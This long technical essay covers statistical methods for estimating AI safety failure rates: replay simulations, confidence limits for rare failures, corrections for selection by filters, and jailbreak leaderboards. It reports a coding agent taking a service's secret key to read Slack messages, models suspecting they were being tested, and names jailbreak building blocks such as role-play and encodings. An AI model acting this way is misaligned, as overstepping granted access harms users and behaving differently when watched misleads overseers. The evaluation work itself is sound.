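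GPT-5.6 Sol had 73 serious flags (0.135% of tasks), and Astra had 34 (0.063%). A flag counts as serious if a reasonable user would probably not expect the behavior and would strongly object to it. In one case, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages while investigating duplicate notifications. If we treat the two counts as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in serious flags runs from about 30% to 69%. Milder flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, but Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol.

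OpenAI tested how realistic the simulation was by having GPT-5.6 Sol guess which of two versions of a task was the original. It picked the simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. If models behave better when they suspect a test, this would make Astra look safer than it is. Excluding every task in which either model's reasoning showed such signs gave a similar reduction in serious flags, about 57%. This is reassuring, but the check misses any suspicion that the models did not write down.

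The tasks came from OpenAI staff, whose requests and access rights differ from customers', so OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about its internal use of Astra. Estimating the rate for customers would require a sample of their tasks or a way to weight the staff's tasks to match them.

### Selection that remains in a replay

Replaying real conversations avoids deliberately selecting hard prompts, but other kinds of selection remain. Each prefix contains the older model's replies, and the user was responding to those. If the older model refused a request and the user gave up, the log lacks the later messages that a more compliant model would have received. The 2.5-fold figure suggests that such effects were modest between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues caution that this does not show how well the method would work for a model with very different abilities or tools.

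Privacy rules and technical limits also exclude some conversations. The ChatGPT study left out users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, along with temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. People may well choose temporary chats for sensitive subjects. If the excluded conversations made up 20% of traffic and failures were five times as common in them as in the rest, the true failure rate would be 1.8 times the measured one. The check after release would not reveal this error, because it excludes the same conversations.

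Safeguards on the older system also affect which conversations are available to replay. If a filter ended a conversation at the third message, there is no fourth message to replay. If the provider banned an account, the log has none of the requests its owner would have sent later. A new system with looser filters or fewer bans would receive some of these missing requests.

Users also change what they ask. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that models tended to perform worse after deployment as users' prompts became less like those in the training data. In the ChatGPT study, the typical failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI was also updating its instructions to the models during that time. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations. This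 would reduce the error from gradual changes, but recent conversations can't show how people will use an ability that no earlier model had.

### When a test finds no failures

A replay may turn up no cases of a rare failure, which does not mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

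p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

After n cases without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, is good when n is above about 30.

In the coding replay, neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. With a sample of 54,218 tasks, such actions could still occur as often as about once in 18,000 tasks. To support a claim that a failure occurs less than once in ten million conversations, a developer would need 30 million conversations without that failure.

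OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average, and would contain none 37% of the time. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

The rule of three assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. When looking for new kinds of misbehavior, the ChatGPT study assumed more cautiously that its audit would reliably detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. It also allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, its limit was therefore 0.0029%, nearly seven times the rule's limit.

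The cases must also be independent draws from the target population. Fifty replies to each of 200 prompts are not equivalent to 10,000 separate requests, because prompts differ in how easily they produce a failure. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested two small open models on 5,694 prompts. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 4,923 prompts produced no failure in five attempts, but 790 of those (16%) produced at least one in a run of 150. Five attempts without a failure don't show that a prompt is safe, since they are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45% on that prompt. They were enough to estimate the average for Gemma 3n E4B, whose overall share of unsafe replies was 0.63% in both the short and the long runs, but the number of prompts known to cause failures rose from 84 to 290 in the long runs.

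Claude Opus 4.8 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, which gives an upper limit of 2.3% on its failure rate. But that limit would apply to real browsing only if the scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter.

### Determined attackers

Average failure rates in ordinary traffic are poor evidence about skilled attackers, who send very few of the requests. Suppose one conversation in a million comes from a skilled attacker, who succeeds half the time. These attacks add 1 in 2 million to the overall failure rate, a tenth of the lowest rate that OpenAI expects to measure. If a new model let every such attack succeed, the overall rate would barely change, but successful attacks on a service with 100 million conversations a day would rise from 50 to 100 a day.

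Attackers also look for the kind of request with the highest failure rate and then keep using it, whereas an average failure rate weights each kind by how often people send it. A weakness that no ordinary user has triggered adds nothing to the average until somebody finds it, and publishing it could change the mix of requests within a day.

A replay keeps the user's messages fixed, so an attacker in an old log cannot adapt to the new model's replies. The log may contain attacks that worked on the old model, but not those that people will invent for the new one. None of the 20 categories in the GPT-5.4 study is specifically for biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI describes Deployment Simulation as a complement to red-teaming and other adversarial tests, which remain necessary for rare and severe failures. For skilled attackers, it is more relevant to measure how often new attacks on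 the new system succeed as the attackers get more attempts or more time.

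## Correcting for cases that are missing because of their outcome

Weighting works when somebody has recorded whatever made the sample differ from the target population. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) gives the example of a drug trial that enrolls too many severely ill patients. Researchers can correct for the excess if severity is the only thing that links enrollment to recovery.

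This weighting method usually fails when a safety filter has removed the missing cases. Suppose a filter gives each request a danger score and blocks everything above 0.7. An analyst who weights by topic would use the chemistry questions that passed to represent the ones that were blocked, even though the blocked ones had higher danger scores. Weighting by danger score doesn't work either, because no request above 0.7 reached the model, so there are no such cases to weight.

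In the invented log of 1,000 harmful requests, the model gave harmful answers to 180 of the 600 that got past the input filter. Nobody knows how it would have answered the 400 that the filter blocked. Economists and medical statisticians have dealt with samples like this since at least the 1970s, either by setting limits on what the missing outcomes could have been or by modeling how the cases went missing.

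### Limits that need no assumptions

The economist Charles Manski recommends starting with what the data imply if we assume nothing about the missing cases. As Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains, any rate splits into a part that comes from the observed cases and a part that comes from the missing ones. With Y = 1 for a harmful reply and S = 1 if the log contains the model's reply,

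P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = 1) × P(S = 1) + P(Y = 1 | S = 0) × P(S = 0).

The log gives three of the four numbers on the right. The harmful share of the observed replies is 0.3, and the shares of observed and missing cases are 0.6 and 0.4. The fourth number, the harmful share of the missing replies, could be anything from 0 to 1, so the model's unfiltered harmful rate lies between 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.18 + 0.4 = 0.58.

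These limits are 40 percentage points apart, which is the share of cases that are missing. A log of a million requests with the same proportions would give the same limits. Dominitz and Manski (2025) make this point about surveys in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. Surveying more people doesn't narrow the limits if the same share decline to answer, so researchers need either a different kind of data or an assumption.

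Statisticians have long complained that such limits are too wide. William Cochran and two other statisticians suggested a similarly cautious approach to survey nonresponse in 1954, but Cochran later judged the resulting ranges too wide to be useful. Recent US election polls often have response rates below 2%, which would leave a range of at least 98 percentage points. Manski replies that a wide range correctly describes what the data can support, and that analysts can narrow it by adding assumptions one at a time, so that readers can decide which ones they believe. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

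The table applies this to the log.

| Assumption about the 400 blocked requests | Model's unfiltered harmful rate |
|---|---|
| None | 18% to 58% |
| Harmful answers at least as common as among requests that passed | 30% to 58% |
| Harmful share within 20 points of the 30% among requests that passed | 22% to 38% |
| Both of the above | 30% to 38% |
| Same harmful share as among requests that passed | 30% |

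The assumption in the second row relies on the filter catching dangerous requests, as it is supposed to. It would be false if the filter mostly caught crude requests that the model would have refused anyway. The 20 points in the third row are arbitrary. Dominitz and Manski discuss the same kind of limit for polls, where it caps how far nonrespondents' candidate preferences can differ from respondents'. An evaluator who used such a limit for a filter would need evidence for the number, such as results from an earlier model tested with and without the same filter.

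*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proposes narrowing the limits with guesses from a language model. For example, many customers never rate a service, but a language model can guess their ratings from their chat transcripts if the company has them. The guesses may be inaccurate, but among customers with the same true rating and known characteristics, they must be unrelated to whether the customer left a rating.

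That condition probably fails for blocked requests. A language model asked to guess how another model would have answered is likely to be influenced by the same alarming words as the filter, so its guesses would be related to blocking even among requests with the same true outcome.

### Heckman's selection model

In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, Heckman (1979) tried to get a single estimate instead of a range. He applied his method to women's work and pay. Economists could observe a woman's wage only if she had a job, and the women who chose to work were not a random sample, so Heckman modeled the decision to work alongside the wage.

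In modern notation the model has two equations. For case i,

selection: the outcome is observed if zᵢγ + uᵢ > 0

outcome: yᵢ = xᵢβ + vᵢ.

Here x and z are known features of the case, such as its topic and length, and β and γ are the weights on those features. The terms u and v cover everything else that the features leave out. Heckman assumed that u and v follow a joint normal distribution with standard deviations of 1 and σ and a correlation of ρ. If ρ is zero, the selection causes no bias once the analyst has accounted for x. ρ is negative if the filter reacts to a sign of danger that the features don't record and that also makes a harmful reply more likely.

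The average outcome among observed cases is then

E[yᵢ | observed] = xᵢβ + ρσλᵢ, where λᵢ = φ(zᵢγ) / Φ(zᵢγ).

φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point, so Φ(zᵢγ) is the probability that case i is observed. The ratio λ is called the inverse Mills ratio. It is close to zero for cases that were almost certain to be observed and grows as observation becomes less likely.

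Suppose a judge scores each reply from 0 to 100 for harm, with σ = 20 and ρ = −0.5. If a kind of request passes the filter 60% of the time, λ is 0.64, and the replies we see score on average 6.4 points lower than the model's replies to all such requests would. The gap is 0.3 points for a kind that passes 99% of the time and about 17.5 points for one that passes 10% of the time.

Heckman's estimator has two steps. The analyst first uses all the cases, including those with missing outcomes, to estimate each case's chance of being observed, and calculates λ from that chance. The analyst then runs an ordinary regression on the observed cases with λ as an additional variable. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and xβ without the λ term estimates the average outcome for all cases with features x, whether or not they were observed. The first step requires the features of blocked requests, so an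 analyst whose records include only requests that reached the model can't carry it out without estimates from another source.

Heckman called selection bias a specification error because a regression on the observed cases alone leaves out λ, a variable calculated from each case's probability of being observed. Features that affect only selection can then seem to affect the outcome. For example, if a filter is stricter with new accounts, the requests it lets through from them will be milder than those from old accounts. An analyst could conclude that the model answers new accounts more safely, although the model treats all accounts the same.

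Most safety scores are built from yes-or-no outcomes, which need a different version of the model. Mai, Du and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias*, warn that adding λ to a non-linear classifier is not a valid correction, because the formula for the average error changes. The usual alternative is to model the two outcomes jointly. Chawla and Karakoulas (2011), in *Learning From Labeled And Unlabeled Data*, describe one such model, the bivariate probit, for lenders who know whether a customer defaulted only if they approved the loan. Applied to a filter, it assigns these probabilities to the three things that can happen to a request:

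- passed, harmful reply: Φ₂(xβ, zγ; ρ)
- passed, harmless reply: Φ₂(−xβ, zγ; −ρ)
- blocked: Φ(−zγ).

Φ₂ is the two-variable version of Φ. The analyst finds the values of β, γ and ρ that make the whole log most probable. Φ(xβ) is then the estimated chance of a harmful reply if the filter were off.

If the analyst has no features, any value of ρ fits the 1,000-request log perfectly, but each value implies a different answer.

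| Assumed correlation (ρ) | Model's unfiltered harmful rate |
|---|---|
| +1 | 18% |
| +0.5 | 21% |
| 0 | 30% |
| −0.5 | 43% |
| −1 | 58% |

The two extremes are Manski's bounds. Without further information, Heckman's approach can't rule out any value between them, so an analyst who reports 43% has assumed that ρ is −0.5.

### Finding something that moves the filter but not the model

The further information usually comes from an exclusion restriction, the assumption that at least one feature affects whether a case is observed but does not directly affect the outcome. To estimate women's wages, economists have used the presence of children in the household, assuming that children affect whether a woman works but not the wage an employer would offer her. That assumption is easy to dispute, since years spent at home may lower later pay.

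An AI provider could estimate how its model would answer some of the requests its filter normally blocks by varying the filter's threshold at random. Suppose a random half of all requests face the usual threshold, which lets 60% through, and the other half face a more lenient one, which lets 80% through. Because the split is random, both halves contain about the same mix of requests. The model gives harmful answers to 18% of all requests sent in the first half and 29% in the second. The extra 20% that got through account for this difference of 11 percentage points, so 55% of those borderline requests led to a harmful answer, compared with 30% of the requests that pass the usual threshold.

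This is direct evidence that the filter blocks requests the model handles badly. In the bivariate probit, only a correlation of about −0.5 fits both halves, and it gives a harmful rate of about 43% without the filter.

The 43% estimate still depends on assuming a normal distribution. Both thresholds block the most suspicious 20% of requests, and the estimate is correct only if about 70% of those would have led to harmful answers. Without that assumption, the lenient half alone puts the rate between 29% and 49%. This range is half as wide as the original and requires no assumption about the requests that remained blocked.

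Manski describes a way to combine limits from several groups that share the same underlying rate. In one example, three doctors' records limit their patients' chance of survival to 0.4 to 0.7 for the first doctor, 0.2 to 0.6 for the second and 0.5 to 1 for the third. If the true chance is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in all three ranges, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. The first doctor's range is the narrowest but doesn't affect the result, because the third doctor's range sets the lower limit and the second's sets the upper.

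Combining the limits from two thresholds on the same filter can't give a narrower range than the lenient threshold gives alone. Every request that passes the strict threshold would also pass the lenient one, so the lenient limits always lie inside the strict ones. Combining limits from filters of different designs could narrow the range. For example, if a second filter put the rate between 25% and 70% on another random half of the traffic, combining this with the original 18% to 58% would give 25% to 58%.

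Providers may also have useful records of times when requests went unfiltered by accident. Microsoft's Azure lets requests through unfiltered when its filter is down or too slow. An outage affects dangerous and harmless requests alike, so the requests sent during one should resemble the usual traffic. Requests that went unfiltered because the filter was slow are less useful, since slowness may affect long prompts most and prompt length could influence the model's answer.

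Even a randomly assigned threshold could violate the restriction if the provider assigned it by user instead of by request. A user whose first attempt was blocked may reword the request, so later requests would differ between users with strict and lenient thresholds. A lenient threshold in a live product also exposes people to more harmful answers unless a later safeguard catches them.

Without an exclusion restriction, the estimates depend on the exact shape of λ. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (Mai and Wu, 2023) explains that λ is nearly a straight line over a wide range. For requests with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of passing, which are evenly spaced on the model's scale, λ falls in roughly equal steps, from 1.16 to 0.80 to 0.50. If the same features appear in both equations, the regression can hardly distinguish λ from a combination of those features,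 and a small change in the data can change the estimates a lot. Mai and Wu cite a simulation in which plain regression on the biased sample did better than Heckman-type models without a valid restriction.

One proposal is to let a program choose which features belong in the outcome equation, since 20 candidates already allow more than a million combinations. The program searches for a combination that fits the observed outcomes well and gives a correlation within a range the user considers plausible. This saves work, but a good fit among observed cases can't prove that an excluded feature has no effect among the missing ones. Randomization by the provider is much stronger evidence of that.

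### The evidence from lending

Banks have the same problem as anyone who studies a filtered model, because they learn whether a customer repays only if they grant the loan. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) tests the remedies on unusually good data. Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have rejected. Of the customers approved at random, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of those accepted in the usual way.

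The researchers trained models to predict who would default, using different corrections for the missing applicants, and tested them on the random sample. The score in the table is the AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who repaid. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ignoring rejected applicants | 0.798 |
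| Bivariate probit | 0.744 |
| Heckman's two-step method, with a more flexible outcome model | 0.803 |
| Weighting | 0.804 |
| The researchers' own method | 0.817 |

The bivariate probit did clearly worse than no correction, and the two-step version barely improved on it. Kozodoi and colleagues say this is because a simple parametric model performs poorly with 2,409 noisy features, and because Heckman-type models do badly when acceptance and repayment are closely related, as they are when the lender's existing model is accurate. Their own method leaves out the rejected applicants least like the accepted ones, assigns guessed labels to some of the rest, and adds those to the training data.

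They also ran simulations in which they controlled why outcomes were missing. When the lender decided entirely by a formula that used recorded features, Heckman's method performed poorly. They then had the lender override some decisions based on a feature hidden from the model, which made the outcomes missing not at random. Heckman's method outperformed theirs once the lender overrode more than 20% of decisions.

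When the analyst can see an automated filter's inputs, the filter resembles the lender with a fixed formula, so these results are a reason not to use Heckman's model in that case. The model would be more likely to work with a filter that also uses information missing from the analyst's records, such as the account's history or a human reviewer's decision. But the comparison is loose, because the AUC measures how well a model ranks people, while an evaluator wants to know how often a system fails.

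A second experiment in the same study is closer to that problem. The researchers tried to predict how a credit model would perform on the random sample without using the sample's outcomes. When they tested the model only on accepted customers, the error in its estimated AUC was typically 0.123, and weighting raised it to 0.128. Their best approach had an error of 0.011. They took each rejected applicant's default probability from an earlier credit model, used these probabilities to simulate outcomes many times, and averaged the results.

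An evaluator could try the same correction with a filter's danger scores. But those scores predict whether a request is dangerous, not whether the model would have answered it harmfully, so someone would first need to check them against real replies.

Manski's limits also show that the lender's random sample doesn't match the rest of its data. The rest contains 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applications, an acceptance rate of 69%. If 39% of the accepted applicants defaulted, the overall default rate would be only 58% even if every rejected applicant had defaulted too. The random sample's default rate was 66%, so either the dataset must lack many rejected applications or the random sample must come from a different mix of applicants. Elsewhere the paper puts the lender's historical acceptance rate at 20% to 40%. At those rates, an overall default rate of 66% is possible and implies that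 73% to 84% of rejected applicants would have defaulted.

### Two systems that answer different prompts

Refusals cause a related problem because two systems' scores may cover different prompts. Suppose testers send the same 1,000 prompts to systems A and B. A answers 80% of them, and 10% of its answers are harmful. B answers 60%, and 9% of its answers are harmful. A answers every prompt that B answers.

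The economist David Lee published a method for such cases in 2009. He was studying whether job training raises wages. Researchers can observe wages only for people with jobs, and the training itself affects who has a job. His method trims the larger group to the size of the smaller one twice, once by dropping its highest earners and once by dropping its lowest earners.

Of A's 800 answers, 80 were harmful, and 200 were to prompts that B declined. If all 80 harmful answers were to prompts that B declined, A's rate of harmful answers on the 600 prompts that both systems answered is 0%. If none were, it is 80 / 600, or 13.3%. B's rate on those 600 prompts is 9%, so A could be up to 9 percentage points better than B or up to 4.3 points worse. The published figures aren't enough to determine which system did better on the shared prompts.

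In general, if a is the harmful share of A's answers and q is the share of A's answers that went to prompts B declined, A's rate on the shared prompts lies between

max(0, (a − q) / (1 − q)) and min(1, a / (1 − q)).

Because q is 25% here, the comparison with B's 9% would be certain only if A's harmful share were below about 7% or above about 32%.

The limits also depend on the assumption that A answers every prompt that B answers. Without it, there might be as few as 400 prompts that both systems answer, and on those A's rate could be anything up to 20% and B's anything up to 13.5%. The assumption is doubtful for two models from different companies, since each may be strict about different topics. It is more plausible when B is the same model as A with an added instruction to be cautious, although either version can still decline, by chance, a prompt that the other answers.

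Testers who gave both systems the same prompts and kept the replies don't need Lee's method, because they can count the harmful answers to the 600 shared prompts. The method is useful to readers of a report that gives only totals, and to a provider that sends each request to just one of two systems.

Medical researchers call this problem truncation by death. *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework* (2026) gives the example of a trial that compares two treatments by measuring patients' quality of life after one year. Patients who died have no quality of life to measure, so their outcome is undefined. Comparing only the survivors would be unfair, because a treatment that keeps the sickest patients alive may have survivors in worse health.

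The usual solution, principal stratification, sorts patients by whether they would survive under each treatment. This gives four groups, and the treatments' effects on quality of life can be compared only in the group that would survive either way, the "always-survivors". The effect in that group is

E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | S¹ = 1, S⁰ = 1],

where Y¹ and Y⁰ are a patient's outcomes under the two treatments and S¹ and S⁰ record survival. Prompts that both systems answer correspond to the always-survivors.

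| | B answers | B declines |
|---|---|---|
| A answers | 600 | 200 |
| A declines | 0 | 200 |

In a trial, nobody can observe the same patient under both treatments, so researchers don't know which patients are always-survivors, those who would survive under either treatment. Zhang and Rubin derived limits on the treatment effect in this group in 2003, according to *Causal Inference with Outcomes Truncated by Death and Missing Not at Random* (2024). That paper covers a harder case, in which some patients died before a final measurement of their immune cells and many survivors' measurements were also missing. Safety tests can have both problems when a model declines some prompts and its answers to others are lost to a filter or a failed judge.

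The analogy with death suits a model's refusals better than a filter's blocks. A model that declines a request gives no answer that could be harmful or harmless. When a filter blocks a request, the model would have replied if it had received the prompt, so the outcome exists in principle but is missing. Manski's and Heckman's methods are designed for missing outcomes, and Lee's for outcomes that exist only for some cases.

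Manski objects more generally to estimating an effect in a narrow group because only that group allows a clean estimate. He compares this to a drunk looking for his keys under the lamppost because the light is better there. The objection has some force here, because the 600 shared prompts exclude everything the more cautious system declined, which may be the most dangerous part of the test. The share of all 1,000 prompts that led to a harmful answer is 8% for A and 5.4% for B. This comparison needs no limits, although B's refusals lower its share.

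### How close safety tests have come

No published AI safety test appears to use Heckman's model or Lee bounds. Applying them to filters and refusals is therefore only a proposal, and the poor results in lending are a reason for caution.

At least one evaluation, *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026), includes worst-case limits. It tested whether outside moderators could tell risky biology requests from harmless ones on the same topics. One moderator, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to return its decisions in a fixed format. When it reviewed answers by OpenAI's o4-mini, 6.5% of its decisions were malformed and therefore missing.

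Mahato's measure was the share of risky requests on which the moderator intervened minus the same share for harmless requests. Leaving out the malformed decisions gave 36.1 percentage points. Counting them all as "allow" gave 27.7 points, and counting them all as interventions gave 51.1. The range is much wider than 6.5 points because the malformed decisions were concentrated among the risky requests, affecting 11 of the 47 in the comparison. The overall share of missing data can therefore seem minor even when an important category has lost nearly a quarter of its cases.

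Even when testers have saved every answer from the model they are studying, judges can fail in the same outcome-dependent way. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, tested several language models as judges with 50 prompts per language. Up to 70% of the judgments on unsafe prompts in those languages failed or were blocked, even though the models had instructions to act only as judges. With 70% of verdicts missing, the worst-case limits on a harmful rate would be 70 percentage points apart.

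### Running the model on blocked requests

An AI developer can find out how a model would have answered a blocked request by giving it the request and saving the reply without sending it to anyone. An economist has no similar way to learn what a woman without a job would have earned, and a lender has to risk money to learn whether a rejected applicant would repay. Running the blocked requests in the log would replace the range from 18% to 58% with a single number. The saved replies are the different kind of data that Dominitz and Manski call for, and they make Heckman's assumptions unnecessary.

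The developer could run a random sample of 100 of the 400 requests instead of all of them. This would improve the estimate more than any amount of additional data from behind the filter. If the model answered 60 of the 100 harmfully, the estimated rate for the whole log would be 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 42%, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

Researchers such as Xin and colleagues already work this way when they control the model. In *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), the test program generates the model's output for every prompt, then passes it to each filter and records whether the filter accepts it. These records let researchers calculate the model-level and system-level rates from the same replies and measure the overlap between the model's failures and the filter's.

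Saved answers also let testers try out a filter later. Mahato had the Gemini moderator review 1,736 saved answers that an earlier moderator had already seen, then had a small toxicity classifier score them too. Because the answers were the same, any difference in the results came from the moderators. But the study started with 2,248 cases, and in 503 of them the provider had refused the request before any outside moderator could act. Mahato couldn't recover those answers from outside, so he could only record the refusals separately to avoid crediting them to any moderator.

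This separation changed one of his main findings. Two setups built on Claude Opus 4.5 passed his test for selective intervention, but the provider had already refused all 47 risky requests and 21 of the 47 harmless ones. One added moderator did not change this selectivity, and the other slightly reduced it.

Developers need to save blocked outputs as well as blocked prompts. In the 1,000-request log, the output filter stopped 120 harmful answers. If the provider had deleted them unread, nobody could be sure they were harmful, and the lower limit on the model's rate of harmful answers before filtering would fall from 18% to 6%. If the filter cuts off a reply partway through, the test system also has to let the model finish the reply out of the user's view, because the first part may not reveal whether the rest would have been harmful.

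A provider might have good reasons not to keep all these records. Some customers' contracts forbid it from storing or reading their requests, and a collection of successful answers about weapons would be dangerous if it leaked. A provider could reduce both problems by using only requests it has permission to keep, judging the replies on an isolated system, and storing only the verdicts. However, using only permitted requests brings back some selection, and a private rerun, like OpenAI's replays of old conversations, covers only the model's next reply.

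## Comparing two deployed systems

A buyer choosing between two AI products may want to know which is safer. A pair of scores supports the claim that system A is safer than system B if five premises hold:

1. The requests come from one target population, and attackers have the same budget of attempts, time or money against each system.
2. Nobody chose the requests because A or B had failed on them.
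3. Refusals, blocks and errors count the same way for both systems.
4. The testers have measured the judge's error rates separately on A's outputs and on B's.
5. Each score belongs to an identified version of the whole system, and users receive that version.

### What goes wrong without them

Without a shared target population, there may be no single answer to which of two systems is safer. Suppose system A fails on 1% of ordinary requests and 30% of jailbreaks, while system B fails on 2% and 10%. A has the lower overall failure rate only when jailbreaks make up less than about 5% of requests.

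Safety scores also depend on how testers combine results. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items from public benchmarks, in several reworded versions and in simulated deployments. Counting only a model's worst result on each item, instead of its average, lowered safety scores by 14 to 37 points and changed the order of some models. An attacker who can rephrase a request will get closer to the worst result than to the average.

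A safeguard can look harmful if the defended system is attacked more heavily than the undefended one. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, an automated attack succeeded in 74% of attempts on an undefended model and 75% on the same model with a prompt meant to encourage refusals. The prompt probably didn't help the attacker, because the difference is well within the margin of error, and the attacks on the defended model started from the results of the undefended run and searched further.

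If testers pick prompts that system A failed on, A will look worse than an equally safe system B, as in the earlier example where two equally safe models scored 60% and 25%. Prompts that a third system failed on can also bias the comparison. If the third system is an older version of A, for example, it probably shares more weak spots with A than with B.

Counting blocked requests differently for two systems can create a gap where none exists. For example, a script might drop the requests that B's filter blocked, which raises B's rate. Judges can also refuse to grade a response. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the main AI judge declined to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, and counting these as failed attacks would have lowered the success rate against each defense by 7 to 9 points. If a judge mostly declines to grade the worst answers, counting them as failed attacks favors the system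 that produces them.

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations that cover much of the list. They ask testers to define what they are measuring, choose estimands whose comparison would support the intended claim, and check that complying with each prompt would count as harm. They also ask testers to report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method, with a statistical correction if the errors differ. The recommendations do not address the last premise, that the score was measured on the version people use.

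### FAR.AI's shared test

One public comparison meets several of these premises. In July 2026, FAR.AI published a leaderboard of safeguards and a Minimal Standard that it thinks every leading model should meet. Under the standard, no known or easily found version of any jailbreak on a set list should reliably get a model to give usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

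For the test in *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play framings, text encodings and invented earlier conversations. They combined these into 1,000 random attacks and 500 attacks designed by an experienced red-teamer. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 harmful goals in one domain.

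| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

All four systems faced the same attacks, and the expert did not tune them to any one model. The researchers used the providers' commercial interfaces, so the results are closer to system-level scores than most published jailbreak results. How many times safer one system appears than another depends on the attacks. For example, Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini in the random set, but only 1.7 times as many in the expert set.

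Running every attack on every goal against four models would have taken 2.16 million trials. The researchers therefore tried each attack on eight goals per domain first, and continued only if it worked on at least four. This saved a lot of money and probably discarded few effective attacks, since an attack that works on 75% of goals has about a 97% chance of passing the screen.

The judge's mistakes are a bigger problem. In a check against human labels, the automated judge missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of other responses as successful. At those rates, an attack would have to work on about 98% of goals to reach a measured 75%. In biology, the judge missed about a third of successful jailbreaks, so even an attack that worked every time would score only about 67% on average. An earlier model, Grok 4.3, had ten universal jailbreaks in biology, so the judge must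 miss fewer successes on some attacks. Even so, Grok 4.5's count of zero in biology is weak evidence that none exists.

Timm and colleagues conclude that the judge's errors do not affect the relative results. This is convincing for the gap between 385 and zero, but less certain for closer comparisons, because the human check used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 instead of the newer Claude and GPT models in the table. Attacks on those two older models rarely succeeded, so there were few successes for the judge to miss.

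The test also left out attacks that adapt to a system's replies, which can be much more effective against well-defended systems. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A system that fails the standard lacks protections its competitors already use, but passing shows only that a system withstood the attacks in this test.

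*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) recommends that every benchmark list the languages, jurisdictions and kinds of deployment it leaves out, so that readers can judge whether the omissions matter. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a shared test, argues that the choice of systems, attacks, judge and reporting rules needs governing as models change, because together they shape the evidence.

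### Tying a score to the system people use

Buyers need to know whether the system described in a safety evaluation is the one they will get. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examined the public documentation of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them for others. None published enough for an outsider to connect a safety evaluation to the system being served. An outsider would need a versioned name for the system the developer evaluated, a matching identifier in the live service, and a statement of which changes lead to a new evaluation.

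The audit also ran four small probes, each of which points to a way a comparison could fail.

- Some systems redirected an unsafe request without refusing it. A judge that recognizes only refusals and harmful answers would have no category for these replies.
- The model DeepSeek V3 behaved differently at different endpoints, the addresses through which developers reach it. A score from one endpoint may not apply to another.
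- A single deployment behaved differently depending on the language, so a test in English may give a different ranking from a test in another language.
- Behavior varied over 30 days of repeated testing with randomness turned down, so two systems tested a month apart may differ partly because of the date.

The audit could not attribute these differences to a particular cause, because nothing public connects the live systems to specific versions.

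*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine developers and seven hosts on their public documentation and found the same gap. The table shows how many of the developers met each condition.

| Condition | Developers |
|---|---|
| Offer dated or versioned model names | 9 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 |
| Name the tested version with an identifier that developers can call | 1 |
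| Let outsiders match a live reply to the evaluation of that version | 0 |

Anthropic is the only developer in the third row, and Abraham and Bucknall give it partial credit. Some of its dangerous-capability results are the highest scores across several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-thinking", but the live service offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card does not specify which dated version produced the scores.

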